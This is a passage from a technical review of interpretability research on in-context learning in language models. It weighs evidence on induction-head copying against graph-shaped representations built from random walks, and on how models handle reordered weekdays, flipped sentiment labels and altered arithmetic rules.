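A model could do well at this task by remembering which words have followed the current one and repeating one of them. Park and colleagues call this the memorization solution and compare it with the model's accuracy. In their simplest version, the copier succeeds if the current word has already appeared in the context and fails if it hasn't. If *l* earlier words are independent random draws from *n* possible words, the chance that all of them miss the current word is ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*l*. The copier's expected accuracy is therefore

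*p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l*

A more cautious copier needs two earlier sightings. Its accuracy is lower by the chance of exactly one sighting:

*p₂ = p₁ − l (1/n) ((n − 1)/n)^(l−1)*

For a grid of 25 words, one of the two cases in the main comparison, the formulas give these values:

| Words of context | Copier needing one sighting | Copier needing two sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 6% |
| 25 | 64% | 26% |
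| 50 | 87% | 60% |
| 100 | 98% | 91% |

Neither curve matches Llama's accuracy on the 25-word grid or on a 50-word ring, where the model shows a slow phase followed by a fast one. Park and colleagues cite this as one reason to reject memorization as an explanation. They also argue that copying wouldn't explain why the representations reorganize.

The mismatch rules out less than Park and colleagues suggest. Both baselines assume a copier that is perfect once it has enough sightings. A real copying mechanism would probably start out weak and grow stronger as matches accumulate, so its curve would lie below both baselines. The model's accuracy generally lies there too on honeycombs of 48 to 286 words. The researchers take this as a hint of a different underlying process, but accuracy below a perfect copier's is poor evidence that the model does more than copy. Accuracy above the one-sighting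 curve would be stronger evidence, because the model would then be predicting neighbors it had no chance to copy.

The formulas also ignore that a walk doesn't draw words independently and can always turn back. The word before the current one is therefore always a valid answer, and a model that just repeated it would score 100% from the second word on without remembering anything else. Llama's slow start shows that it doesn't begin with this rule, but it could still be partly using the rule when it scores high later in a walk.

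Kapl and colleagues ran graph tracing on three-by-three and four-by-four grids with models of 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Some models were conventional, some had grown by duplicating layers during training, and some passed the text through the same layers more than once. Each of the 200 trials for a given size and grid used a new assignment of common nouns to positions and new walks from every starting word. For a better baseline, they counted how often the current word had already appeared with a successor, once or twice, in the walks themselves, instead of assuming independent draws. They describe the resulting curves as showing when copying becomes possible. This is a more modest use of the baselines than Park and colleagues made, because it doesn't treat the curves as upper limits on what a model could learn about the graph.

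Asking for a transition that the prompt never contains directly tests whether a model is only copying. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on a hidden four-by-four grid. Each position has four words of its own, and the walk shows one of them at random at each visit, so the prompt can reveal that two positions are neighbors while leaving out some pairs of their words. After about 2,000 tokens, the model favored valid next words even when the prompt had omitted the pair. Copying can't produce this result, because the right answer never followed the current word in the prompt. The model must have treated words from the same position as interchangeable to some degree. This doesn't show that a model goes beyond copying in Park and colleagues' easier task, where copying would be enough.

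### Replications in other models

The basic result has held up well. Park and colleagues found similar maps and curves in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, in Llama-3.2-1B, and in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They had to search for the rings, which they plotted from a different middle layer in each of the four models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring appeared in the second and third components instead of the first two. On the grid, Ransome's replication in Llama-3.1-8B matched the accuracy Arditi had measured.

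*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to Qwen3-4B-Base and to five graph shapes. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from layer 20 activations whether two words are neighbors. It did clearly better than the same method applied to random vectors, which performed at chance. The graph was about equally recoverable regardless of how many shots came before the walk, so the number of shots did not determine whether the representation formed here.

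Lepori and colleagues tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on grids and on lines, with many random assignments of words. In addition to normalized energy, they used distance correlation, which compares how far apart two words are in the model with how many steps separate them on the graph. This measure also takes account of words that aren't neighbors. Both measures generally improved with context, but the context size at which the distance correlation peaked varied widely:

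| Model | 16-word grid | 25-word grid | 16-word line | 25-word line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 300 | 100 | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 850 | 1,550 | 450 | 500 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 350 | 650 | 1,200 | 1,350 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 100 | 800 | 150 | 200 |

The lengths count steps of the walk for grids and pairs of neighbors for lines. They mark where the match is best, not where it starts to improve, so they are not thresholds. They show no steady trend with model size, and the larger grid doesn't always need more context. They also depend on the prompt format. The table's figures are for sequences placed in the model's own reply. When Lepori and colleagues put the sequence in the user's message instead, the best length for OLMo on the 16-word line rose from 150 to 1,400. Such a large shift could occur if the match is almost equally good over a wide range of lengths.

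The structure didn't always last. OLMo 2 13B's representations formed the 16-word line quickly but lost it much later in the same prompt. Park and colleagues' account, in which the energy keeps falling as the context grows, doesn't predict this loss.

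## What produces the graph-shaped representations, and whether the model uses them

Park and colleagues believe that the graph-shaped map lets the model predict valid next words, while Arditi believes that it is a by-product of copying. If Arditi is right, the map can change suddenly without any change in what the model can do, and researchers who watch representations for early signs of new behavior may be misled.

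### Copying the next word

An induction circuit can solve the task by copying. When a walk contains "apple bird", the previous-token head records in the vector for "bird" that the preceding word was "apple". The next time "apple" appears, the induction head attends to the positions that followed it earlier. If "bird" followed "apple" twice and "house" followed it once, the head splits its attention roughly two to one, and both neighbors become more probable predictions.

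Arditi tested whether Llama-3.1-8B works this way by ablating heads, which means setting their outputs to zero. To find the right heads, he used a method from Olsson and colleagues and gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again. In the second half, an induction head attends 31 positions back, to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. A previous-token head attends one position back throughout. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on both measures, removed up to 32 from the top of each ranking, and averaged the accuracy over 16 walks:

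| Heads removed | Rule-following accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
| 32 random heads | about 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% |

The intact model scores 71 points above chance, which is about 19%. Removing 32 induction heads, or 3% of the model's attention heads, lowers its score by about 50 points. Removing 32 previous-token heads lowers it by about 60, but this result is less specific, because the removal would probably also impair anything else in the model that depends on word order.

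Copying therefore seems to account for most of the accuracy. The 21 points that remain without the top induction heads could come from weaker induction heads. Accuracy kept rising with context after Arditi removed the strongest ones, as it would if weaker heads did the same job less well. It stopped rising when he removed the previous-token heads. Without those, few positions carry the "follows apple" mark that induction heads use.

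Induction heads also matter outside this puzzle. Kapl and colleagues found that removing them from models with 3 billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy and worsened predictions late in ordinary documents, especially in models built by reusing layers.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, the model reads a walk on a 36-word grid and then a five-word test walk that did not appear earlier. Early in the prompt, it scores neighbors and non-neighbors about the same. With a long context, it scores neighbors higher. The test walk is new, but its individual steps are familiar, because a six-by-six grid has 120 possible steps and each one appears eight or nine times on average in 1,024 tokens. The experiment therefore rules out the replay of whole five-word strings, but not copying by an induction circuit, which doesn't need the whole string to have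 appeared before.

### How mixing neighbors draws a map

Copying explains the accuracy but doesn't by itself explain why the words form a grid. Arditi's ablations suggest that copying and the grid are linked through previous-token heads, which carry information from each word to the next. Without the 32 strongest of these heads, the words no longer form a grid on the map. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads instead leaves the grid in place but lowers accuracy to about 40%, so the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions.

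Those heads add something of the preceding word to each vector, and in a walk the preceding word is always a neighbor. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for "apple" becomes a mixture of "apple" and its neighbors. To check whether such mixing is enough to draw a grid, Arditi gave each grid word *i* a random vector *e_i* of 4,096 numbers and mixed the vectors once:

*ẽ_i = e_i + (average of e_j over the neighbors j of i)*

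Before the mixing, PCA shows a shapeless cloud. After it, PCA shows a clear four-by-four grid.

The reason is easiest to see on a ring of 16 words. Any assignment of numbers to these words is the sum of a constant and waves that rise and fall a whole number of times around the ring, from one to eight. Mixing multiplies a wave that rises and falls *k* times by 1 + cos(2π*k*/16). This nearly doubles the slowest waves, in which neighbors have similar values, and removes the fastest, in which neighbors have opposite values. Random vectors contain all the waves equally, so the two slowest, a sine and a cosine, start with about 13% of the variance. Mixing raises their share to 37%. They become the first two principal components, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

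The full vectors are much less ring-like than this map. If each random vector has a squared length of 1, the squared distance between two mixed vectors is about 1 for neighbors, 2.5 for words two steps apart, and 3 for every other pair, so the word on the far side of the ring is no farther away than the word three steps along. PCA builds the circle from overlaps between nearby words, so a map of the whole graph doesn't prove that the model represents anything beyond each word's surroundings. Distances that kept growing past three steps would be better evidence that it does.

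Arditi also looked for mixing in individual activations. He plotted the activation at each of the last 200 positions of a walk and marked it with the current and previous words. Activations for "math" after "plane" tend to lie between the average activations for "plane" and "math", while those after "egg" tend to lie toward "egg". Other word pairs show the same pattern.

Arditi's toy model omits much of what the real network does. A real attention head first passes the preceding vector through a matrix that discards most of its dimensions, so it can't add that vector unchanged, and the full network repeats and transforms such additions over 32 layers. Arditi also acknowledges that the toy model doesn't explain why the grid appears late in the prompt, since previous-token heads work from the start and the grid should therefore appear early.

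Better averaging can't explain why the map becomes clearer with more context. Park and colleagues averaged over 50 tokens at a context of 200 and again at 1,400, so both maps use the same amount of data, but the later one is clearer. The activations themselves must change between those two points, whereas a mixture of constant strength would stay the same.

### Convergence over context and over layers

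Yang and colleagues offer a fuller theory of how mixing could build the map, using a simplified attention mechanism. They assume, rather than derive, that each position divides its attention among earlier occurrences of the same word, occurrences of its neighbors in the graph, all words in general, and the first token of the prompt. The theory also requires the attention within each group to be spread over the context roughly in proportion to how often each word occurs.

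Given these assumptions, they prove that the representations converge in two ways. Within a layer, all occurrences of word *x* approach a single vector *z_x* as the context grows. At position *k* of the walk, the distance that remains is at most

*γ/√k*

where γ sets the scale. From one layer to the next, these limiting vectors then change according to

*z′_x = ρ_A z_x + ρ_B (average of z_y over the neighbors y of x) + c*

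Here ρ_A and ρ_B are the shares of attention that go to the word itself and to its neighbors. Attention to everything else contributes *c*, which is the same for every word, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the mean. This leaves Arditi's neighbor mixing, repeated at every layer.

Repeating the mixing at every layer makes a large difference. On the 16-word ring, if ρ_A and ρ_B are both one half, each layer shrinks the wave that goes around twice by 11% relative to the wave that goes around once. Over 32 layers, the wave that goes around twice falls to about 2% of its original relative size. The residual stream slows this down because each layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it, but the wave still falls to about 16%. Repeated mixing also carries information one step further along the graph at each layer, so it can separate distant words that a single round leaves equally far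 apart.

This theory fits how the maps change with depth. Pretrained associations between words, such as apple and orange, are mostly unrelated to the hidden graph, so they tend to vary sharply from neighbor to neighbor. Repeated mixing weakens them, while patterns that vary smoothly over the graph survive. Yang and colleagues measured the same trend in Llama-3.1-8B, where the overall normalized energy falls from layer to layer but the energy along the smoothest patterns rises.

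If mixing suppresses sharp variation, occasional errors in the walk should not affect the model's predictions. To test this, they let the walk jump to a random word 1% of the time. The model's predictions included fewer such jumps as the context grew, and eventually none. But copying would produce the same result. In 1,400 tokens, a typical grid word appears about 88 times, and only about one of those appearances leads to a random jump, which would have little effect on a copier that favors the most frequent successors.

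The main weakness of the theory is its assumption about attention. Yang and colleagues report that over 72% of attention weight goes to the same word, its neighbors or the first token. But on the grid, even attention would already put about 28% on the same word and its neighbors, and attention to the first token contributes nothing to the graph shape. A previous-token head also breaks the assumption, because it gives all its weight to one neighbor at a time instead of spreading it over the neighbors. The effect is visible in Arditi's plot, where occurrences of "math" more than 1,200 tokens into the walk still form separate clusters according to the word before them, although the theory predicts that they approach a single point. The formula allows this, since γ could be large, but the occurrences still seem far from converging.

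The convergence rate has no threshold either. The bound γ/√*k* falls smoothly, halving from 100 to 400 tokens and again from 400 to 1,600. It is only an upper limit, so the real distance could still fall faster at some context sizes than at others. But the theory takes attention as given, so it can't explain a jump caused by attention changing as the prompt grows.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that the model both copies and infers the structure of the graph. They built prompts from a four-by-four grid and a 16-word ring by stringing together 100-token stretches of walk, with a set probability that each stretch came from the ring. They then fitted the accuracy on each graph with the S-shaped log-odds formula and let the starting log-odds depend on the graph's complexity:

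*b = b₀ − λC*

*C* is four bits per link in the graph, or 96 bits for the grid's 24 links and 64 for the ring's 16. If λ is positive, the model has a stronger initial bias against the grid than against the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues expected a copying circuit to yield a λ near zero, because such a circuit counts transitions the same way on any graph.

The fitted λ was positive. In prompts made only of ring walks, accuracy also rose sooner than it did on the grid. The grid's transition point came later as the ring took up more of the prompt. The researchers treat these results as evidence that the model weighs whole graphs against each other.

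An induction head, which copies words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word, could produce the same pattern. It has a fixed amount of attention to divide among those words, and there are two of them on the ring and an average of three on the grid. Suppose it can add a total of 6 to the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Each ring neighbor gains 3, which multiplies its weight by about 20, and each grid neighbor gains 2, which multiplies its weight by about 7. If every word started with a weight of 1, the neighbors would have a combined weight of about 40 on the ring and 22 on the grid. The ring would therefore look easier even though the head does not measure the graph's complexity.

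The delay on the grid also follows from counting. When half the prompt comes from the ring, a copier has to read twice as much text to see the same number of grid steps. With only two graphs in the experiment, λ is the difference between two starting values divided by 32 bits, so anything that makes the grid harder than the ring can look like a penalty for complexity. More graphs, including some with equal complexity but different numbers of neighbors per word, would help separate these explanations.

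Kowalyshyn and colleagues use the maps to argue against copying. When they gave both graphs the same sixteen words and an equal share of the prompt, PCA recovered both shapes, each in its own set of components. They argue that copying would instead produce one blended shape.

Principal components are always at right angles to one another, so the right angle between the two shapes isn't informative. Mixing each word's vector with those of its ring and grid neighbors can still leave two separate maps. Suppose that each vector receives equal shares from its ring neighbors and its grid neighbors, and that the two arrangements are unrelated. Mixing then multiplies the smoothest ring patterns by about 1.43 and the smoothest grid patterns by about 1.36, compared with 0.93 for the average pattern, so both sets stand out. They are also nearly independent of each other, so PCA would tend to place them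 in different components. This is a rough estimate, and a simulation with random vectors like Arditi's could check it.

Copying can also keep predictions for the two graphs separate. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads that match longer chains of preceding words, so that induction heads can favor earlier passages resembling the current one. In an interleaved prompt, the best matches would usually come from the same graph as the current passage.

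Kowalyshyn and colleagues' own measure of structure doesn't clearly support them either. They predicted that the geometry would match the graph more closely as the context grew, which should have lowered the normalized energy, but the energy rose slightly.

### Swapping and steering activations

The same researchers used activation patching to test whether the model's predictions depend on information about the graph. This method replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. They made 200 pairs of prompts, each with a grid walk and a ring walk that ended on the same word. They ran the ring prompt, replaced the vector at its last position with the one from the grid prompt, and measured how far the model's preference shifted from ring neighbors to grid neighbors. On a scale from 0 (no shift) to 1 (a complete shift), the effect was 0.60 at layer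 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

Any account of how the model does the task would predict the layer 30 result, because the last vector that close to the end of the network already contains a nearly finished prediction. Transplanting it transfers the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by looking separately at grid links that never appeared in the ring prompt. The patched model came to favor these links too, but only in the later layers. But the transplanted vector came from the grid prompt, where the links did appear. An average step occurs about 29 times in 1,400 tokens of a grid walk, so the model could have copied it many times before the transplant. A stricter test would leave some links out of the grid prompt.

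They also tried activation steering, computing the average difference between final vectors in grid and ring prompts and adding it to new ring prompts. At its natural size, it moved the model's preference 9% of the way toward the grid. At five times that size, it moved the preference 45% of the way, whereas a random vector of equal length moved it 2%. One fixed direction can't encode the neighbors of every possible current word, so this result is better evidence than the patching for a general signal of which graph is in use.

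The signal could be simple, though. The grid's inner words appear twice as often as its corner words, while all ring words appear equally often. If the words kept their places across prompts, a direction that only made the inner words more likely would also favor grid neighbors over ring neighbors on average.

### Moving and deleting the map

The experiments above intervened on whole vectors or on an average difference. Park and colleagues intervened on the map itself. They took the vector of the last word in a walk and changed its first two principal components to match those of another word, leaving the rest of the vector alone. If the map guides the model, it should now predict neighbors of the other word. They did this in 1,000 contexts per graph, moving the last word to every other position in turn, and counted how often the model's top prediction was a neighbor of the target:

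| Intervention | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |

These effects are large for a change to two or three directions out of 4,096, but Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and claim only that the components have some causal role.

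Copying could also explain the result. The words differ most along the first two components, so giving "apple" the coordinates of "house" also makes its vector more similar to that of "house". An induction circuit might then retrieve the words that followed "house" without using any map. A more revealing test would be to move a word to an empty spot on the map, such as the midpoint between two words, and check whether the model predicts the words nearby.

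Ransome deleted the map instead. He first compared the directions it occupies in repeated runs. The map lay in nearly the same directions each time when the same words kept their places on the grid, but the directions barely overlapped when he shuffled those words into new places. This surprised him, but neighbor mixing predicts it, because shuffling changes which neighbors are mixed into each word's vector.

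One experiment kept the layout fixed and combined the maps from ten runs into a three-dimensional subspace that held 93.3% of their variation. Removing this subspace from the model's activations lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%. When three random dimensions were removed instead, accuracy was 89.7%.

Ransome then combined this deletion with Arditi's ablations. Removing 32 of what he calls copy heads left accuracy at 28%, and deleting the map as well lowered it to 20%, barely above chance. Arditi's figures suggest that these are the previous-token heads. If the map contained only what those heads write into it, deleting it after removing them should have made no difference. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how the copying heads contribute to performance, not a mere by-product.

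His experiment is the most direct evidence that the model uses these directions, but the random control is weak. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 carry almost no important information, whereas the three he deleted help to distinguish the sixteen words. An induction circuit has to recognize the current word before it can find earlier occurrences of it, so making the words harder to distinguish would also hurt a model that only copies. A fairer control would delete three directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't reflect the grid.

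The 20-point loss therefore shows that the model uses information stored in the directions where the map appears. It is not yet known whether the model uses the arrangement of the words in that map.

### Using the map for a different task

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the learned representations causally affect the model's responses in contexts other than the one that produced them. They call a representation flexibly deployable if it does, and inert in a given context if it is present but has no causal effect on the model's response there.

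In the simplest experiment, the model predicts the next word of a walk, which appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the reply, the model can continue directly from the last word, while in the user's message a few formatting tokens separate the walk from the answer. Across 1,000 assignments of words for each graph, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models reliably named a valid neighbor when the walk was in the reply but struggled when it was in the user's message. The graph-shaped geometry was about equally good in both cases, and if anything slightly better in the user's message.

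Lepori and colleagues also tested whether models could use the map with a larger context. They lengthened the walks to 1,500 steps, but the models still struggled, so any threshold for using the map in this format lies beyond that point.

An induction circuit would fail in much the same way, because the current token is no longer a word from the walk after the formatting tokens. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that the map alone drives the predictions, and it fits copying fairly well.

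In the harder task, the model sees the walk, then examples of a rule such as "the answer is the word two rows below", and has to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the open models reached about 40% for both this rule and a simpler one that moves down one row.

Even these scores may overstate what the models can do. For the one-row rule, naming any word that appeared next to the new word in the walk would be right 33% of the time. The two-row rule blocks this shortcut, but it has only eight possible cases on a four-by-four grid, and the prompt shows six of them. Those six pairs and the question mention thirteen of the sixteen words, so guessing among the other three would also be right 33% of the time.

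Some models scored over 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also found that the geometry was worse in the examples than in the walk, although the words were the same. Neighbor mixing offers a simple explanation. In the walk, every word follows one of its neighbors, but in the examples it usually follows something else, which a previous-token head mixes in instead.

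Four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did better. Most of them predicted next words well, and some applied the rules with fair accuracy when the words were in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored near 100% once the prompt described the grid. They could also usually recognize from a walk that the words formed a grid, which is easier than knowing where each word belongs. Since these models write out their reasoning and their activations are not public, their scores don't show whether they had an internal map that they failed to use.

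Larger models may make better use of structure from the prompt. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) stated an order instead of showing walks. They then replaced the activation for one item with that of another, and the larger models answered with the item that followed the replacement in the stated order. The effect was clear in Gemma with 31 billion parameters and Qwen with 27 billion, but it weakened or reversed in smaller versions. Llama-3.1-8B didn't represent the stated order at all. A stated order gives a model different evidence than a random walk does, but Arditi, Ransome, Kowalyshyn and colleagues, and Park and colleagues all relied mainly on Llama-3.1-8B for their interventions, so their findings may not carry over to larger models.

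## Reordered weekdays and flipped labels: context against pretrained meaning

The grid words had no obvious connection with one another, so the prompt contradicted little that the model had learned in pretraining. But weekday names, sentiment labels and arithmetic symbols have strong pretrained meanings. When a prompt gives them a new role, that role may replace the pretrained structure inside the model, or the two may coexist while the model's predictions follow the prompt. The predictions may also never switch to the new role. Researchers have found coexistence and failures to switch, but no clear case of complete replacement.

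### A new ring beside the calendar

Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for the seven weekdays lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring that linked days far apart in the week, then filled the prompt with random pairs of neighbors from that ring. At layer 21, the calendar circle still occupied the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

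The vectors have room for both. Suppose the new ring steps through the week two days at a time: Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday. If *d* numbers the days from 0 to 6 in calendar order, the two rings have these coordinates:

*calendar ring: cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)*

*new ring: cos(2π·4d/7), sin(2π·4d/7)*

These four patterns are orthogonal to one another, so the model can add the new ring without disturbing its representation of the calendar order. Other shuffles may partly overlap with that representation.

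The Dirichlet energy, which sums the squared distances between neighbors in the new ring, fell in the third and fourth components, where the new ring appeared. A total over all components would partly hide this drop, because the calendar circle adds to the energy for as long as it persists. In the two-day example, a calendar circle of radius 1 contributes about 17, compared with about 5 for a new ring of the same size.

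It's a little surprising that the calendar ring remains dominant. Arditi's neighbor mixing, applied once to this example, would multiply the new ring by 1.62 and the calendar ring by 0.78, so the new ring would roughly double relative to the calendar ring. Either the calendar ring starts out much larger or the real mixing is weaker than that.

### The predictions switch anyway

At first, the model predicts days in calendar order. These predictions drop steeply after a little context, then fade slowly as predictions that fit the new ring replace them.

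One would expect the drop to come first, because rejecting an old rule takes less evidence than learning a new one. A single pair such as "Monday, Friday" is evidence against the calendar order, but it shows only one of the new ring's seven links. Showing every link at least once takes about 18 random pairs on average.

The slow decline in calendar predictions is harder to interpret. A model that no longer used calendar order and spread its probability evenly over the seven days would still give 29% to the current day's two calendar neighbors. If Park and colleagues scored calendar predictions by the total probability on those two days, part of the apparent persistence of calendar order could come from this even spread.

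The model's behavior thus switches while the old representation still accounts for most of the variance, so a researcher who looked only at the first two components would have missed the change. Variance measures how far the vectors spread along a direction, but a prediction also depends on how strongly later layers respond to that direction. For example, if the calendar pattern has a spread of 10 and a response weight of 0.1, it moves a word's score by 1. A new pattern with a spread of 3 and a weight of 1 moves the score by 3, even though its variance is 9 and the calendar's is 100. An induction circuit could also produce the new predictions by copying, without using either ring.

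Llama-3.1-8B doesn't seem to rely on the circle even for some questions about the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which day comes three days after Friday, and it answered 92% of them correctly for steps of up to a week. They traced the calculation to ordinary addition at layer 18. The model turns the day into a number, adds, and converts the sum back into a day in later layers. When they inserted the activations for "6 + 8" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. A circle of answers became clearly detectable at the final position only at layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

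Ordinary text also leaves the calendar ring in place. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took 16-token web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The vectors for a given day scattered across excerpts by 0.65 of the ring's radius. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven vectors reduced the scatter to 0.23. The preceding text therefore mostly moves all seven days together and preserves their arrangement.

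They also found that clock time and weekday occupy almost separate directions. Moving a weekday's vector halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a "late–early" direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Evidently, a word's vector can contain two structures while a given prediction depends on only one of them.

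When they moved a vector around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. The same movement at layer 28 had a smoother effect. Later layers can therefore turn a gradual change in an early representation into an abrupt change in behavior.

### Flipped sentiment labels

In a flipped-label test, the prompt labels glowing reviews "negative" and scathing ones "positive", and the experimenter checks which label the model gives to a new review. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on several classification tasks with 16 examples per class. When they flipped every label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the true labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so the model mostly followed the prompt. GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.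 The researchers concluded that the ability to override pretrained meanings emerges with model size. They kept the number of examples fixed in this comparison, so it doesn't locate a context-size threshold.

The results also separate learning a new mapping from giving up an old one. Google's Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models further trained to follow instructions, did better than plain PaLM when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". But they were worse at following flipped labels, and never did so more often than chance. These models could learn a mapping from examples, so the old meaning of the labels must have held them back.

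Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured performance at every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Llama 2 models learned to tell which of two people had written a private message, a task they couldn't have seen in training. But when the labels contradicted pretrained preferences, performance typically leveled off before the models had fully adopted the new mapping.

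A permanent plateau would count against the log-odds formula from the coin-flip section, in which the new hypothesis always becomes more probable than the old one given enough examples. But a very slow rise can look like a plateau. If the discount exponent α is 0.9, ten times as many examples increase the accumulated evidence by only 26%.

### Whether small models can switch

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. His main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero in every condition. But it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which no answer can do, so it would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

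His accuracy figures are more informative. With two labels, every valid answer that misses the true label matches the flipped one. This gives the following shares of flipped answers on short movie reviews:

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
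| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

The base Llama model gave mostly flipped answers by the eighth example, even though each prompt began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment. The switch was incomplete, since a full one would put the model's share of flipped answers near the 92% it scored with correct labels. The shares were still rising when the experiment stopped, so the results are better evidence of an unfinished switch than of an inability to switch.

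Tasks with more labels can show the stage between the old mapping and the new one. On news topics, Krishna Kumar replaced each of four labels with the next one in a cycle. With no examples, the instruction-trained Llama gave the true label 76.0% of the time. With eight examples, it gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the replacement label only 20.8% of the time. The remaining 35% or so of its answers matched neither. As with the weekdays, the old mapping weakened before the new one replaced it.

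*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also contradicts the idea that small models can't learn flipped labels. All the models in its flipped-label test improved with examples, including three with 1.2 billion to 1.4 billion parameters. Improving doesn't mean that a model gave the flipped label most of the time, but it does show that small models don't simply ignore such examples. Size probably still matters, though the 8-billion-parameter Llama did on movie reviews what the much larger GPT-3 couldn't do on average across tasks. This comparison is rough because the tasks and prompts differed.

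### A fitted switch with three labels

Bigelow and colleagues used sentences from financial news and rotated the three labels (positive, neutral and negative) so that each took on another's meaning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varying numbers of examples and measured the probability it assigned to the rotated label. They also steered its activations between the standard and rotated mappings. The model switched to the rotated labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it needed in their persona tasks. The researchers had chosen their tasks expecting nearly 100% success within 128 examples.

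The fitted belief model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results on held-out data. The held-out data came from particular steering strengths, and the fit still included the full range of example counts at other strengths. The correlation therefore doesn't show that anyone could predict the switch from short prompts alone.

An ideal observer would switch much sooner. Suppose the standard mapping gives each rotated label a 10% chance and the rotated mapping gives it 90%. Each example then adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of the rotated mapping. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, the observer would switch after three or four examples. A switch at 32 examples would require starting odds of about 1 to 10³⁰. A strong prior alone is therefore unlikely to explain a long delay. It seems more likely that the model learns much less from each example than the observer does.

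### Arithmetic with altered rules

Labels can be swapped by changing one word at the end. *MatheMagic*, whose curves appeared in the opening section, tests more fundamental changes.

 Its nine rules include swapping the meanings of operators, reversing the digits of every number and adding a constant to every result. In the last case, with a constant of 5, the prompt would show "123 + 10 = 138". *MatheMagic* reports these average accuracies when models had to work out the rule from examples:

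| Model | 0 examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama3 8B | 18.4% | 28.5% | 32.7% | not run |

The scores start near 20% because the ordinary answer is also right under the altered rule for about a fifth of the questions. The smallest model in the table never scores above that level, the clearest failure to switch in any of these experiments.

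Most of GPT-5's improvement comes within the first eight examples. These averages over nine rules can't show whether it switches abruptly on individual ones.

With few examples, Qwen2.5 72B often made the error of using ordinary arithmetic. With more examples, it did so less often on most rules, but it made more errors that fit neither ordinary arithmetic nor the new rule. It began to stop using ordinary arithmetic before it could apply the new rule, much as Llama began to drop the old labels in the news topics task before it could apply the new ones. For reversed digits and swapped digits, it still often used ordinary arithmetic after 512 examples.

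Extra training in mathematics made switching harder. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while the math-specialized version scored 20.4%. For most models, stating the rule helped far more than adding examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% when given the rule and no examples, but only 47.2% when given 512 examples without the rule. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from finding the rule rather than setting ordinary arithmetic aside.

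Llama3 8B is the odd case, since its accuracy fell sharply after 128 examples. Its context limit allowed at most 256 examples, so the drop came as the prompt approached that limit. Its scores also varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points at 64 examples. The drop could be a return to ordinary arithmetic, but trouble with long prompts seems at least as likely. Sorting the errors by type, as the researchers did for Qwen2.5 72B, would help distinguish these explanations.

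### Why complete replacement is hard to find

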